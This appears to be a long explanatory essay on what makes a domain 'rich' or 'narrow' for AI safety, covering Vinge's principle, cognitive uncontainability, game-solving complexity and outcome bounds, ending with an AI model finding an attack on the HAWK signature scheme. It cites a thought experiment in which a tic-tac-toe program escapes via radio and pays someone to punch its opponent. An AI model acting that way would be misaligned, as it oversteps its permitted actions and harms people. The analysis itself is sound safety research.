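# What makes a domain rich or narrow: the proposed criteria and how well they predict unlisted strategies

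## Rich and narrow domains: the original definition

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, a domain is a setting in which an agent pursues a goal, together with an observer's description of that setting. Chess and the stock market are both domains. Someone deciding whether to let a very capable agent act in a domain wants to know what it could do there. The domain is narrow if that person can list the agent's options, or at least put a limit on what they could achieve, and rich if not. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, drew this distinction in a group of entries on Arbital, a website of linked explanatory articles.

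Tic-tac-toe is a narrow or a rich domain depending on how much of the world is included. The rules alone make a narrow domain, with a three-by-three grid, at most nine moves, and a way of playing that never loses, which most adults learn after a few games. A superintelligent opponent could not find a better one. The domain becomes rich when it also includes the room, the human player, and the computer, because knowing the grid perfectly doesn't help against strategies that go outside the game. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines a program that modulates its own transistors to act as a radio, gets onto the Internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face.

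In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky calls chess "logical", or formal, when it is treated as if the universe contained only the board and two disembodied players, and the rules were unalterable laws of physics. In real-world chess, people can also be bribed, drugged or shot. Of the two, Yudkowsky considers only real-world chess a rich domain.

### The two clauses

The Arbital entry *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that (1) the space of possible strategies is "too large and irregular" for us to find all the best ones, and (2) what we know of its mechanics does not let us easily set "absolute bounds" that rule out some event or put some goal beyond an agent's reach. We will call these the search clause and the bounds clause.

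A domain needs more than a large number of options to satisfy the search clause. If two players each name a whole number up to a trillion and the higher number wins, the best choice is obvious because the options follow a regular pattern. In chess, a pawn standing one square further up the board can turn a winning plan into a losing one, so the player has to examine individual cases, and there are too many to examine them all.

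The bounds clause concerns events and goals more than actions. It depends on whether the observer knows enough about how the domain works to rule things out. For example, a person may not know how an opponent will play tic-tac-toe and still be certain that no play will put a tenth mark on the grid.

Both clauses refer to an observer, so whether a domain satisfies them depends partly on what that observer knows. Tic-tac-toe is narrow for an adult who knows the drawing strategy, but the same formal game satisfies the search clause for a four-year-old who doesn't know it and cannot find all the best strategies. The bounds clause refers to *known* mechanics, so two people with different knowledge of chemistry can rule out different things in the same laboratory.

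Richness also comes in degrees. Yudkowsky's ordering runs from formal tic-tac-toe through formal chess and formal Go to tic-tac-toe in the real world, then the human brain, the Internet, and finally the real world as a whole. Go has vastly more positions than tic-tac-toe, yet real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above formal Go, so the size of the game cannot explain the order. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks higher because it includes physical players and a physical computer. The ranking is not quantified, and it would be hard to quantify because the definition has two criteria and no way to weigh them against each other. If one domain is harder to search and another is harder to bound, the definition does not settle which is richer.

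### "And" or "or"

Arbital's definition joins its two clauses with "and". AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer by a team of AI safety specialists and volunteers, gives nearly the same clauses but joins them with "or". This changes which domains count, though it looks like an editing slip.

Formal chess is the case to try. It satisfies the search clause, because no human being can search out all the best strategies. On the natural reading it fails the bounds clause. The rules are complete, everybody has them, and they exclude every event except some arrangement of pieces on sixty-four squares that ends in a win, a loss or a draw. With "and", then, formal chess is not rich, which agrees with Yudkowsky's verdict. With "or" it is rich, and AISafety.info in fact offers chess as the example of a domain that qualifies through the search clause alone. (Its example for the bounds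 clause is geopolitics.)

Yudkowsky's verdict on chess only makes sense if the bounds clause is about what the rules of the domain visibly allow. Whether White can force a win from the opening position is surely a "goal of interest", and we cannot easily work out the answer from the rules, but only because it takes too much search. The mechanics of chess are fully understood. If that kind of difficulty satisfied the bounds clause, the clause would hold wherever the search clause made some interesting goal hard to settle, and there would be little point in having both.

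The opposite case is a sealed box with two buttons and unknown wiring, where a person may press one button once. The search clause fails because anyone can list the two possible actions, but the bounds clause holds because nobody can say what pressing a button might set off. The box therefore counts as rich if the definition joins the clauses with "or", but not if it joins them with "and".

Yudkowsky's own usage doesn't settle the matter. In *Logical game* he denies that formal chess is rich, but in the next sentence he reserves "definitely, indisputably" narrow for formal tic-tac-toe, as though the denial about chess were open to dispute. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives a third account, on which a problem is rich when more computing power keeps improving on the best solution so far. Formal chess would easily qualify. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's long 2022 list of reasons to expect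 advanced AI to end in catastrophe, includes the two ideas as separate items. One is that people cannot mentally check all the possibilities that a smarter system examines, and the other is that the system's outputs pass through a huge and partly unknown world before they have their effects. He treats each as a difficulty by itself, which is closer to joining them with "or" than with "and".

AISafety.info adds a rule of thumb: any domain in which we go on discovering better strategies must be rich. This follows from the "or" version, because if people keep finding better strategies, they had not yet found the best ones, which is enough to satisfy the search clause. It doesn't follow from the "and" version, which requires both clauses. Players could go on improving their chess openings for another century, and the formal game would still not be rich because its rules bound everything that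 can happen. A long stretch without improvement doesn't show that a domain is narrow, since players may have reached the best strategy or may all have stopped looking in the right place.

Joining the clauses with "and" excludes formal chess, even though it supplies the standard example of a machine whose moves its makers cannot foresee. Joining them with "or" puts formal chess in the same class as geopolitics, even though formal chess players don't have to worry about actions outside the rules, such as a punch in the face. It seems better to keep the clauses separate and ask what sort of surprise each one predicts, which requires a more exact definition of surprise.

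### Vinge's principle

The usual argument that smarter agents will surprise us goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's recollection of trying a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author would have to be as smart as such a character to know how the character would think.

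Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends this idea to agents in general, claiming that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. It argues that if a novice could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, the novice could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move it would make in each position. Novices can't play that well, so they can't predict every move.

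The argument rules out predicting *all* the moves, but not predicting some of them. If a player in check has only one legal move, anyone can name it. The argument also applies only to unaided prediction. A commenter on the Arbital entry points out that a person could find Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program on paper. This is right in principle, and the entry's wording, "without machine aid", allows for it, but the calculation would take far too long to be useful.

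The restriction to domains without perfect play also matters. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a general proof that people cannot accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. If they could, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. But making the same decisions does not imply equal intelligence in formal tic-tac-toe, where an ordinary adult plays perfectly and so matches a superintelligence without being as smart. The proof therefore needs a premise that the domain is rich, or something like it.

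In tic-tac-toe, several moves are often equally good, and then nobody can predict which one a perfect player will choose. The observer still knows every option and what each would lead to. Failing to predict a move is therefore weak evidence that there is anything the observer doesn't understand.

A person can be unable to predict a player's moves and still be nearly certain of the result. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, and its article *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to distinguish it from ordinary ignorance. A person assigns probabilities to Deep Blue's next move. If there are twenty legal moves, five per cent for each would be well calibrated. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The person has the same expectations about each player's next move, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

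Deep Blue chooses move z only if its estimate of the chance of winning, written EU, satisfies EU[z] > EU[y] for every other move y. If its human opponent thought z unlikely, then z is probably better than the opponent supposed, better even than the move that had looked best, and the opponent's prospects are worse than they had seemed. The same unexpected move from RandomBlue, by contrast, is probably just a bad move that came up by chance.

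### Cognitive uncontainability

Yudkowsky's idea of cognitive uncontainability is broader than Vinge's principle, which is about predicting moves. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind or predict precisely what it can and can't do. Like richness, uncontainability depends on the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board, but the novice easily contains it in the wider world, knowing that it will not tip the table over.

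Yudkowsky notes that an agent need not be smarter than the observer to surprise them. It might search a part of a rich domain that people handle badly and find things they hadn't thought of, even if it is less competent overall. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. So a surprise is not by itself a sign of superior intelligence, and researchers can use fairly weak agents to test what makes a domain rich.

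Yampolskiy defines cognitive uncontainability as the inability to predict an agent's specific actions precisely and consistently. This doesn't distinguish between not knowing which move an agent will choose and not knowing what its options are. A perfect tic-tac-toe player choosing among equally good moves would count as uncontainable under his definition, but is clearly containable under Yudkowsky's.

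Strong cognitive uncontainability is more demanding, since it requires the agent to know facts that the observer lacks and to use them in strategies that the observer could not recognise as successful even after seeing them. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. This person might think of running cold river water over the walls and floors, and would certainly understand the idea if someone else suggested it. But a sketch of an air conditioner would give them no reason to expect cold air, because they would not know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, or that electricity can drive the compressor. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls this kind of strategy "magic" and argues that we should expect it in the domain of human minds, which people understand poorly.

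Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says that superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies ordinary uncontainability, by Vinge's principle. It also says that rich domains are more likely to have rules unknown to us, which strong uncontainability requires. The first inference rests on the search clause and the second on the clause about imperfect knowledge of the mechanics, so the two clauses probably predict different surprises.

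### Three kinds of unlisted route

An evaluator is whoever lists an agent's options in advance. If the agent then does something that isn't on the list, one of three different things could have happened.

A surprise may be only an unforeseen move, a particular action that nobody predicted but that belongs to a kind of strategy already on the list. For example, Deep Blue might move a knight to a square its opponent had ignored, where it supports the attack on the king that the opponent already expected. Vinge's principle alone implies only this kind of surprise.

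An unlisted strategy is a kind of strategy that the evaluator missed, even though it uses only actions and causes that the model includes. For example, a novice might list only two kinds of strategy for formal chess, capturing pieces and attacking the king. The opponent instead makes quiet waiting moves until the novice has no harmless moves left and must wreck a sound position, a situation called zugzwang. The novice knew all the rules and every move was legal, but the list didn't include this kind of strategy.

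A route outside the model works through actions or causes that the evaluator's description leaves out, such as the bystander's punch or the air conditioner. The evaluator may leave something out despite knowing about it. The human playing tic-tac-toe knows that people take bribes and would see at once why bribery works, but had not counted it as part of the game. The medieval householder, by contrast, had no concept of the refrigeration cycle. Strong uncontainability covers the householder's ignorance but not the tic-tac-toe player's omission of something they already knew.

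Decision theorists have a similar distinction. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes two ways, drawn from the work of Karni and Vierø, for a person to become aware of more. Let Ω be the set of possible states of the world that the person considers. In refinement, Ω stays the same and the person learns to describe new events within it. In expansion, Ω grows to Ω ∪ Ω′. A novice who discovers zugzwang has refined, because the games that contain it were already among the legal games and the novice only lacked a way to pick them out as a group. The tic-tac-toe player who meets the bribed bystander has to expand. The parallel isn't perfect, since the paper is about beliefs and doesn't cover agents searching for strategies, but it suggests that the boundary between an unlisted strategy and a route outside the model is real.

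The boundary between an unforeseen move and an unlisted strategy is less sharp, because it depends on how finely the evaluator describes strategies. "Makes some sequence of legal moves" covers every possible plan in formal chess, so it is useless as a forecast, while a list of exact moves would turn every small surprise into a new strategy. The evaluator has to fix the level of detail before the agent acts, because anyone choosing it afterward could get whatever count of surprises they wanted. A coarse list can still be informative. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine of unknown purpose, where people who found metal pipes or superconducting cables could make a fair guess at what those parts were for.

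An outcome bound is a justified statement that no agent, however capable, can achieve more than a certain result. The absence of such a bound is different from each of the three. Formal tic-tac-toe has a bound, because the player who goes first can always force at least a draw, so no opponent can beat a competent first player. A bound is stronger than a forecast, such as "Deep Blue will win" or the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion, quoted by Yampolskiy, that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, proposes looking for things that the laws of physics exclude. Such an exclusion would be a bound if we know physical law well enough.

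An evaluator can have a list of a domain's strategies without a bound on their payoff, or a bound without a complete list. A single game of formal chess is worth at most one point to the winner, however many unlisted strategies are found. If a bound is tight enough, the evaluator may not need the list. In share trading, the methods may all be familiar (buy, wait, sell), but nobody can say the most that a better trader could earn with them.

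### What a criterion has to do

If "rich" means that the observer cannot list or bound what a stronger agent could do, then calling a domain rich restates the prediction and can't also be evidence for it. A useful criterion has to identify some other property of the domain, one that an evaluator can assess before the agent acts. Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe story shows why the timing matters. He remarks that the program's options "would have included, in retrospect," things that affected the real world, but this becomes clear only after the program has bribed the bystander and the human has been punched. AISafety.info's rule about better strategies is somewhat more useful because people can consult the record of a game they have played for centuries, but it doesn't help with a domain that has no history.

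The criterion should also get the easy cases right. It must classify formal tic-tac-toe as narrow for an adult who knows the game, and tic-tac-toe in a room as rich when one of the players is a highly capable agent with physical hardware. People disagree too much about formal chess for it to be this kind of test, and it is better used to find out what accepting a criterion commits someone to.

The hardest requirement for a criterion of richness is that it distinguish domains where surprises occur from those where they don't. If almost all real-world domains are rich, as Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* claims, a criterion could agree with that claim in every case and still not help someone choose between two real settings for an agent. To help, it would have to predict where an agent will find an unlisted strategy or a route outside the model, and where it will find nothing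 new. The candidates are a large space of states and actions, rules that the evaluator does not fully know, actions that affect causes left out of the model, strategies that can be combined without limit, and room for greater skill to improve results.

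## The size of the space of states and actions

The most obvious feature that might make a domain rich is its size, meaning how many situations can arise in it and how many actions an agent can take in each. People who write board game programs have counted both for decades, so size is at least easy to define.

### Positions, games and policies

The state-space complexity of a game is the number of legal positions that players can reach from the start. In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 positions. Many of these are impossible, such as a board with five Xs and no Os. Removing them leaves 5,478, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same position.

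The branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position. Game-tree complexity measures the work needed to settle who wins by looking ahead. Strictly, it is the number of end points in the smallest tree that includes every legal move down to a given depth and settles the result from the starting position. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large game, so people usually estimate it as b^d, where b is the branching factor and d is the length of a typical game. Othello has about 10 legal moves per position and a game lasts about 58 moves, which gives 10^58.

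| Game | Positions | Game-tree complexity | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | 10^5 | 4 |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 10^40 | 2.8 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 10^58 | 10 |
| Chess | 10^44 | 10^123 | 35 |
| Go (19 × 19) | 10^170 | 10^505 | 250 |

Most of these figures are rough estimates. The trees are much larger than the sets of positions because players can reach the same position by making moves in different orders.

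A deterministic policy is a plan that assigns one fixed action to every state. If there are |S| states and |A| actions available in each, there are |A|^|S| such policies. Ten states with two actions each give 2^10 = 1,024 policies, and 100 states with nine actions each give about 10^95.

Counting policies is even less informative than counting positions, although policies are closer to what Arbital's definition calls strategies. In tic-tac-toe, the first player may have to choose in one position with nine free squares, 72 positions with seven, 756 with five and 1,372 with three. That makes 9 × 7^72 × 5^756 × 3^1372 policies, or about 10^1245. Tic-tac-toe has far more policies than Go has positions, yet it is narrow for any adult who knows how to force a draw. Most of the policies differ only in positions that the player's own earlier moves would rule out.

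### Degrees of solution

A large game would be less of a problem if people could work out its result without visiting every position. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, distinguishes three degrees of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved when we know the result of perfect play from the starting position. It is weakly solved when we also have a strategy that achieves this result with a reasonable amount of computing. It is strongly solved when we know the outcome from every position that could arise.

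Hex has an ultra-weak solution that shows the first player can win but not which moves are good. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that same strategy, because an extra stone is never a disadvantage. Both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since a draw is impossible, the first player must have one. This argument works on a board of any size.

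This matters in practice to someone facing a stronger opponent. The first player in Hex may know that a winning strategy exists and still lose, because they don't know what it is. A weak solution protects a player by giving an outcome bound. Jonathan Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers in 2007, and anyone who follows their solution can be certain that no opponent, however intelligent, will beat them.

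Othello is the largest game that anyone has weakly solved mainly by searching. Takizawa proved that perfect play leads to a draw. From the 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, he picked 2,587 whose results would together be enough to prove the draw. Proving those results meant solving about 1.5 billion later positions with 36 empty squares. The program searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions altogether, which is far fewer than earlier research had predicted and about one in seven billion of the game's estimated 10^28 positions.

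Such savings are possible because a program can show that a move is bad by finding one strong reply, without examining the others. If it always tries the best move first, this cuts the search from about b^d positions to about b^(d/2), or from 10^58 to 10^29 for Othello. Recognising positions it has already met saves more. The computation proved the draw that expert players had already expected.

Takizawa suggested that chess might be next, although it might need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. Nobody appears to have solved a larger game by search since. Kaneko and Yamashita's *Strongly Solving 2048_{4×3}* (2025) covers about 1.15 × 10^12 states in a small version of the sliding-tile game 2048. Work on solving Go is still limited to tiny boards. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) includes a solution of the 4 × 7 board under a rule that forbids repeating any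 earlier position. The board had to be solved again from scratch because results under one version of the repetition rule don't automatically carry over to another.

### Large games with simple solutions

Some games larger than Othello were solved long before it. Gomoku, or five in a row, has about 10^105 positions on a 15 × 15 board, far more than chess, yet Victor Allis and colleagues weakly solved it in 1993. A player who threatens to complete a row leaves the opponent very few sensible replies, so the program could ignore almost all other replies. Losing chess, which was weakly solved in 2016, uses the same board and pieces as chess, but captures are compulsory and the aim is to lose all one's pieces.

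Nim is a more extreme case. Two players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 100 heaps of up to 1,000 objects each, there are 1,001^100 positions, or about 10^300, which is about 10^130 times as many as in Go. Yet a player needs only one rule to play perfectly.

The rule uses the exclusive-or of the heap sizes, which the player calculates by writing each size in binary and putting a 1 under every column with an odd number of 1s. The player to move is losing if the result is zero and winning otherwise. For example, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The left and right columns each contain two 1s and the middle column contains one, so the result is 010, which is 2.

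A winning move makes the result zero. Applying exclusive-or to 3 and 2 gives 1, so the player takes two objects from the heap of 3 and leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5. The same calculation would turn the 4 into a 6 or the 5 into a 7, and players can't add objects, so this is the only winning move. The opponent's next move changes exactly one heap, which makes the result nonzero again. The first player can then make it zero again on each turn until no objects are left.

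Size is therefore not sufficient for richness, and the most important word in Yudkowsky's search clause is "irregular". Even a close relative of Nim can lack a simple rule. In Sprouts, players draw lines between spots on paper, and the last player able to move wins. A general theorem shows that every Sprouts position is equivalent to a Nim heap of some size, but nobody has a quick formula for finding that size. Researchers still have to search, adding starting spots one at a time, as in *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025).

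### Compressibility as a measure of irregularity

If a game is regular, a short description should be enough to identify its winning positions. In *Compressed Game Solving*, Considine (2024) tried storing sets of positions as finite automata. Such an automaton reads a position one part at a time, moves between a fixed number of internal states, and then accepts or rejects it. For Nim, it only has to track which heap it has reached and the exclusive-or of the heap sizes so far, so the number of internal states grows in proportion to the number of heaps times their maximum size. For a hundred heaps of up to 1,000 objects, about 100,000 internal states cover 10^300 positions.

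Considine also tried Breakthrough, a game in which each side has only pawns and tries to get one to the far end of the board. Storing n positions took roughly n^0.5 to n^0.7 states. One set of 9.5 × 10^13 positions took 640,000 states. The whole project ran on a 2016 laptop. Positions from chess and the board game Amazons compressed less well.

If n positions take about n^c units of storage, the exponent c could serve as a rough scale of irregularity. A value near 0 means the game is very regular, and a value near 1 means there is almost no pattern to exploit. The value is about 0.02 for Nim with 100 heaps, in the middle for Breakthrough and presumably higher for chess. This matches what most players would say about the three games, but the scale has some serious problems.

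How much a game can be compressed depends on how its positions are encoded. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, compressed all the positions of Connect Four with two encodings. The standard one needed about 95 million nodes, the basic units of the stored diagram, and a more compact one needed about 60 million. With the compact encoding, Böck took 47 hours to produce a complete 89.6-gigabyte table of wins, draws and losses, which people had believed was infeasible. With the standard encoding, the computer ran out of memory. A failure to compress a game may therefore show only that nobody has found the right encoding.

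A short description can also be too slow to use. A program of a page or two could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, so chess is extremely compressible by length alone, but the program would never finish in practice. Considine's comparison of methods shows the same trade-off, since plain search stores almost nothing but takes time that grows exponentially with the length of play. A sensible measure would have to use the shortest description that also gives an answer quickly, and there is no general procedure for finding it.

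Even a full solution to a game may not help a person understand its strategies. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes an attempt to build game-playing neural networks by working out their weights by hand instead of training them. The attempt succeeded on six small games but failed to produce a compact circuit that a person could derive for two chess endgames, although complete tables of perfect play exist for both. Someone with such a table knows the best achievable result in every position but may still be unable to explain why a move wins.

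My main doubt, though, would be about what irregularity predicts even if we could measure it. Consider a random 300-digit password.

There are 10^300 possible passwords and no pattern among them, so the exponent is as high as it can be. But the model allows only one kind of strategy, trying passwords, and anyone can list it. (Bribing the person who chose the password is outside the model.) A stronger agent could at most produce an unforeseen move.

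Before Charles Bouton published the winning rule for Nim in 1901, an agent that discovered it would have had an unlisted strategy against everyone, though the game was just as compressible then as it is now. An unlisted strategy is often a regularity that the agent has found and the evaluator hasn't. There are no such strategies to find in a game that has no regularities or whose regularities everyone knows. The risk probably lies between these extremes, and its extent depends on what the evaluator already understands.

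### Small sets of actions

A domain that looks small can also produce unexpected results. The sealed box with two buttons has only two actions, but counting them reveals nothing about what the wiring does. An evolved circuit of ten transistors picked up radio signals that the experimenters hadn't planned for.

An evaluator can count only the states and actions that a domain's description contains. If the description leaves out the wiring, the count will be small no matter how much the button can do. These domains may be large under a count that includes the wiring and the surrounding room, as a defender of the size criterion could argue, but the evaluator can't make that count from the description.

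The number of actions also depends on how they are divided up. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to move forward one metre. If one of its actions is "move forward one metre", the task is trivial, however busy the street. Similarly, the single action "run this program" could contain any plan that a computer can carry out.

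### A score for domain complexity

Doctor and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to turn size into a general score. Their work was part of a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, on AI systems that must cope with unfamiliar situations. They wanted to predict how much trouble an AI system would have moving from one domain to another, such as from a simulator to the open sea.

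They separate intrinsic complexity, which belongs to the domain, from extrinsic complexity, which depends on the agent's skills and goals. They then estimate three things. Dimensionality is the size of the problem, including the counts of positions and games defined above. Sparsity is how rare successful courses of action are. Diversity is how hard the domain is to summarise, which they usually estimate with entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread.

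The scores produce some odd rankings. In one test case, an agent has to craft a pogo stick in a modified version of the video game Minecraft. Doctor and colleagues estimate that the task has 1.2 × 10^60 states and a game-tree complexity of about 10^817, so it ranks above chess on both measures and above Go on game-tree complexity. But making the pogo stick mostly means following a fixed recipe of mining, trading and crafting, and most of the states differ in ways that don't matter to the recipe.

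Their sparsity figure has a similar weakness, because it measures the odds for an agent acting at random and is a very poor guide to how capable agents perform. In a simplified task, an agent must take 12 steps to a tree and then chop it. Only 792 of the 43^13 possible sequences succeed, a proportion of about 5 × 10^-19. An agent choosing at random would practically never succeed, but one that can see the tree just walks over to it.

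Some of the numbers depend on choices that could easily have been different. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Doctor and colleagues divide the cart's track into 100 positions and acknowledge that this precision is somewhat arbitrary. They also stop the game after 100 time steps, which gives a game-tree complexity of about 10^30. With 200 steps it would be about 10^60, the same as their figure for a three-dimensional version with twice as many actions.

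The researchers made CartPole harder with little effect on the scores. When they raised gravity from 9.8 to 250 metres per second squared, the average performance of a standard learning agent fell by about half. But the number of states and actions stayed the same, the estimated share of successful action sequences fell only from 0.117 to 0.112, and the entropy of the observations fell rather than rose.

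Diversity is the most promising of the three measures for predicting unlisted strategies, because it does not count pure randomness as diverse. Doctor and colleagues place the highest diversity at a normalised entropy of about 0.5, halfway between complete order and complete disorder. This fits the contrast between Nim and the random password. But they apply the measure inconsistently, treating an entropy near 1 as a sign of high complexity in Monopoly and of low diversity in a collection of photographs.

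The framework leaves out anything the modeller hasn't thought to include. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that worked in simulation but kept replanning at sea, because noisy sensors gave many different readings for the same situation. Engineers fixed it once they understood the problem, but a score calculated from the simulator's description would not have included the noise. The researchers also leave open whether a more complex domain is always more difficult. They ask how hard a domain is for the agent, not how hard it is for an observer to list the agent's options.

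### What counting is good for

The best argument for using size as a criterion is that an evaluator can calculate it before the agent does anything, using only a description of the domain and some arithmetic. To judge whether the rules are fully known, or whether an action might reach something outside the model, the evaluator has to estimate how much they don't know, and there is no formula for that. The size is sometimes only an estimate too, as it is for chess, but an error of a factor of a thousand makes little difference when the number is about 10^44.

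Counting is also reliable in one direction, when a domain is small enough for a computer to check every state. No strategy inside the model can then beat the calculated result, even when chance is involved. Kaneko and Yamashita found that perfect play in their version of 2048 scores about 50,724 points on average from the most common starting positions. No player can have a higher expected score from those positions without going outside the rules.

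How many states are manageable depends on the technique. Kaneko and Yamashita had a trillion states, too many to handle at once, so they grouped them by the sum of the numbers on the tiles, which rises by two or four each turn. No group had more than about 300 million states, and a personal computer could work through the groups in a few days. An evaluator also doesn't always need every state. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) covers only the positions that can arise when at least one player makes no mistakes. It solves 6 × 6 Othello in this sense, whereas an attempt to list all the game's positions ran out of storage after four trillion.

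A small count can therefore justify calling a formal game narrow, provided that someone actually checks every case. A large count shows only that checking every case is impractical, and there may still be a rule like Nim's that makes checking unnecessary. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, although both games remain unsolved. Any such count takes the rules as given, so it is only as reliable as the evaluator's knowledge of them.

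## Whether the rules are fully known

An evaluator who counts a domain's positions relies on a description of its rules. The bounds clause in Arbital's definition concerns how good that description is, which suggests a second criterion, that a domain is narrow if the evaluator fully knows its rules and rich otherwise. As expected, this makes formal tic-tac-toe narrow, because its few rules are fully known, and the human brain rich, because nobody fully understands how it works. But the criterion is ambiguous, because "knowing the rules" can mean three things.

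Knowing the rules fully can mean having a complete description of the moves and their effects. It can also mean knowing what follows from that description, such as who wins with perfect play, or knowing a limit on the possible outcomes. An adult has all three kinds of knowledge for formal tic-tac-toe. In formal chess, every player has the complete description, but nobody knows whether White can force a win. A physicist may not know what is inside a sealed machine but can still be sure that it won't give out more energy than it took in or had stored.

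### Why complete rules still leave surprises

Complete rules might seem to make a domain narrow. Every legal strategy in chess follows from the rules, so on this view a player who knows the rules already has every strategy, at least implicitly, and no opponent can show them a new one.

The phrase "at least implicitly" is the mistake, because people haven't deduced everything they could deduce. Philosophers call knowing everything that one's knowledge implies logical omniscience, and nobody has it. A ten-year-old who can multiply and divide knows all the rules needed to find the prime factors of a 600-digit number, but could search for a lifetime without finding them.

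An online supplement to a book on AI risk by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, applies this to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. The rules determine every possible game, but neither the human player nor Stockfish can survey them all. When Stockfish makes a move that looks pointless, the human learns that the known rules have a consequence they had missed. In chess, a long enough calculation would in principle reveal all such consequences. (In an undecidable system, no procedure could.)

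The argument does establish the weaker claim that if a description is complete, every strategy is built from moves it contains, so none can use a route outside the model. There can still be unforeseen moves and unlisted strategies, such as the zugzwang that defeats a novice who knows every rule.

### Bounds without lists

Known rules can also yield a bound on what any agent could achieve, even when nobody has listed the strategies. The standard example is a puzzle about covering a chessboard with dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. There are 12,988,816 ways to cover all 64 squares with 32 dominoes. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain after two opposite corners are removed.

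Thirty-one dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other. Each domino covers two neighbouring squares, which have different colours, so 31 dominoes would need 31 squares of each colour. Even a superintelligence couldn't find a way to cover the board, and we know this without checking a single arrangement.

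At most 30 dominoes fit on the board, leaving two squares bare. The proof doesn't show how many ways there are to do that. It also relies on colouring the squares, which isn't part of the rules, and the puzzle would be just as impossible on a board with no colours. People have to discover a bound even when they know the rules perfectly, and someone who hasn't thought of colouring the squares could go on trying arrangements for years.

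A bound holds only under the rules that its proof assumes. For example, the proof that dominoes cannot cover the board assumes that they stay whole, and someone who cuts them in half can cover it.

Chemistry provides a similar bound. In Arbital's example, even an arbitrarily intelligent agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around nuclei, at energies far too small to remove three protons. A chemist can therefore reject any proposed recipe without knowing every reaction that lead can take part in. Like the ban on saws, the restriction to chemical reagents is necessary, because physicists have made minute amounts of gold from lead in particle accelerators.

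### An attack on a public signature scheme

Cryptography is a good test of whether complete rules prevent surprises, because designers normally publish everything about a scheme except the users' secret keys so that other experts can look for weaknesses. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team including researchers at Leiden designed it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

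Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice.

HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attacker sees a disguised description of a lattice and has to work out how it corresponds to the original. The attack uses a symmetry of the lattice, a way of moving the grid so that it lands exactly on itself, as a square grid does after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a suitable symmetry could attack the scheme, but they had not settled whether one could be found efficiently for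 HAWK's lattice. One of the AI agents working on the problem rejected the idea as infeasible before another made it work.

For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. This number still grows exponentially with key size, so the larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the original security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

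Whether this strategy was unlisted depends on the list's level of detail. The entry "exploit a symmetry of the lattice, if there is a usable one" would have covered it, and the earlier proof gave experts a reason to include that entry. A list of attacks known to work would have omitted the strategy.

The figure of 2^64 is more revealing because it was an estimate of the work an attack would take using known methods, not an outcome bound. Nobody had proved that an attack requiring less work was impossible, although two years of failing to find one could easily have felt like proof.

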